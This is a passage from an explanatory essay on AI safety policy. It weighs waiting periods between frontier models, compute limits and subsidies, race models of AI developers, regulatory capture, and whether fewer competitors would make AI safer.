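5. Pacing. The government blocks models that reach set levels of capability without, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him, "corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The extension to internal use matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies had not released. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. He argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, so voluntary restraint by most companies isn't enough.

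The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days, and each one does research twice as fast as the last. If the company uses the new model immediately, it gets as much research done in the next 120 days as the old model would in 240. The table shows what happens when it has to use the old model first.

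| Waiting period | Research done in 120 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0% |
| 14 days | 226 | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 | 25% |
| 90 days | 150 | 38% |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company that expects its rivals to keep going has good reason to wait less than it wants the law to require. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay.

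According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, more than 100 technical employees are also moving to safety and security work, and Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't clearly penalize the company for slowing down.

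A legal waiting period would have at least two weak points. A company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. It could also use a new model for safety research during the wait, as Anthropic's own rule allows, and some of that research would improve capabilities too.

### Limiting and redirecting computing

A government could limit computing instead. Officials can count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But a limit slows research by a smaller proportion than it cuts computing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it. On that assumption, a company that halves its research computing still works at 71% of its former pace, and it would have to cut that computing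 by three-quarters to halve its pace.

Gan also asks where the computing power should come from if a regulator orders a developer to do more safety research. The developer could take it from serving customers, who would get less service while the models improved on schedule. Or it could take it from capability research, which would give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also prolong the danger and delay better products. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose for a given gain in safety.

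In the baseline, taking computing from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of the developer's computing once the most advanced AI is finished. Below that share, customers lose less from a delay in finishing it, so capability research should give up some computing too. The answer also changes if a developer spends more than 64% of its computing on research. Gan finds that one frontier company's accounts put at least 73% of its computing spending outside paying customers. For that company, taking computing from capability research would cause the smaller loss.

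Taking the computing from customers could still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, if they gave up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the dangerous period and the developer did much of the extra safety work early. Doing the work early helps because the knowledge gained protects against every later danger. These figures come from the same judgements about risk as Gan's earlier results, and the model has a single regulated developer, so no rival can speed up in response.

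A rule requiring AI companies to spend 25% of their computing on safety research would be hard to enforce. An inspector can measure how much computing a company uses, but has more trouble telling safety research from capability research. Companies would be tempted to relabel any work that made their products more reliable as safety research.

Some AI races may not need regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers come to dominate when the prize is close and the risk of disaster isn't too high. When the risk is very high, they disappear even without regulation. Rules against unsafe development therefore matter most when the danger is serious but not enough to deter developers on its own.

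### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

A government could also make safety cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which prevents a disaster that would hurt them all. Three numbers determine what happens when the price changes:

- α (alpha) is how strongly safety responds to the computing spent on it.
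- β (beta) is how strongly performance responds to the computing spent on it.
- θ (theta) is how much harder better performance makes it to keep a model safe.

If a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, doubling the computing raises that chance to about 83%. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to about 77%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

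Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when identical developers choose their own spending. A higher price for computing makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips would therefore help if capability is outpacing safety and do harm otherwise. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and it may differ between dangers. It is probably low for the danger that models invent facts, since customers want accurate models, and higher for cyberattacks, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at hacking.

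Giving a single developer a small discount on computing may make the race more dangerous, but a large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety. Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a developer who is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, while subsidising one who is only somewhat more worried often backfires. A government would therefore have to know how worried a developer was, but every company would claim to be very cautious.

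Since developers can use cheap computing for either purpose, paying for safety research directly may be better. New York has announced a $55 million public centre to study whether AI systems are safe and secure. Even with nothing set aside for salaries, that money would buy one year of AI agents for only about 92 researchers, if each used them as much as OpenAI's median researcher does.

### Fewer firms, more resources or a public developer

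Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn used their model of the race to AGI to compare several policies. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises the results, which depend on how crowded the race is:

| Policy | When it helps in the model |
|---|---|
| Fewer firms | The industry shifts resources from speed to safety |
| More resources for each firm | There are few firms |
| Limits on resources | There are many firms |
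| Commitment devices | A firm can convince its rivals that it will stay slow and safe |
| A public developer | It puts safety ahead of speed |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identified a critical market size below which, and only below which, extra resources make AGI safer. Limiting resources can therefore backfire when there are few firms. If a government takes away some of those firms' computing power, it reduces their safety work as well as their speed.

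Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But nobody knows the critical market size. Chip limits in a market of five firms could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how likely and how severe a catastrophe is.

A cautious public developer could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private rivals to slow down. But it would also add a competitor, which raises the risk in the model unless the developer's caution offsets this. UChicago Harris notes that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. A large power might find it harder to keep such a project cautious. For example, the Manhattan Project was public, but the people running it hurried because they feared Germany.

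### Whom do the rules protect?

David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. The charge, as Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, is that Anthropic is using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval while China faces no such delay.

There is a strong economic argument that rules favor large companies, because much of the cost of complying is the same for them as for small ones. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $68 billion spends 0.03% of it on them, and a start-up with revenue of $200 million spends 10%. Established companies also have the staff to advise legislators and can hire the people who write the rules. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic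 and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't show that either person did anything wrong.

Safety rules would hurt developers of open-weight models most. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, add safeguards or withdraw it, so a rule that requires any of these may amount to a ban. These developers also earn less from each user, which leaves them less money to pay for tests. They are also the companies that put the most pressure on frontier developers' prices. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their lead.

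The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish the motive. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed. In August, he responded to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. New York's law works this way. Its fullest duties start at $500 million in revenue, which Anthropic took in about every three days last quarter. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leading company most, since a company that is catching up doesn't advance the frontier.

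Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, and that the public is better off for having food safety rules. Kahn also concedes that big chains cope with the rules more easily, which makes the comparison a little less reassuring. But few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model anyway, so compliance probably isn't what keeps them out.

However, size thresholds could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model by training it on a larger model's outputs, using far less computing than the law's threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch that company, along with many harmless ones. A threshold based on tested capabilities would match the danger better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. A cheap screening test for smaller models might be a reasonable compromise.

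Companies can also shape the rules by weakening them, which the objection leaves out. If Winshell's account is right, this happened to SB 53. A law with small fines and no new liability suits established companies too, because it costs them little and they can still say they are regulated.

### More competitors or fewer?

Competition authorities usually want more firms, because rivalry lowers prices and gives customers alternatives. The race models suggest that having fewer AI developers would be safer. In Gan's model, reducing the number of racing developers from three to two cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. A merger between two frontier developers could therefore make everyone safer even if it hurt customers, and American antitrust law has no obvious way to weigh the safety gain against that harm.

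The race models leave out some of the downsides of a merger. A government that depends on one or two suppliers of powerful AI will find it hard to punish them, a problem similar to the FAA becoming too close to Boeing. Fewer companies would also mean fewer people able to spot each other's mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that competition can lead to too few firms entering the market as well as to a race to the bottom, so reducing the number of firms isn't always the right correction.

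A rule that applies to every developer avoids most of the conflict. In Gan's analysis, placing the same limit on three racing developers lowered the chance of catastrophe to 6%, far below the level reached by removing one developer, and customers would still have three companies to choose from. Competition policy could then favour new entrants below the frontier, where they lower prices without speeding up the development of more dangerous models.

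But a common rule binds only the companies a government can regulate. Amodei would deal with China by tightening controls on chips, blocking its remote use of data centres and cracking down on distillation. These measures would provide more time without an agreement to slow Chinese research. If a foreign developer is close behind, the number of competitors still matters, and regulators at home can't reduce it.
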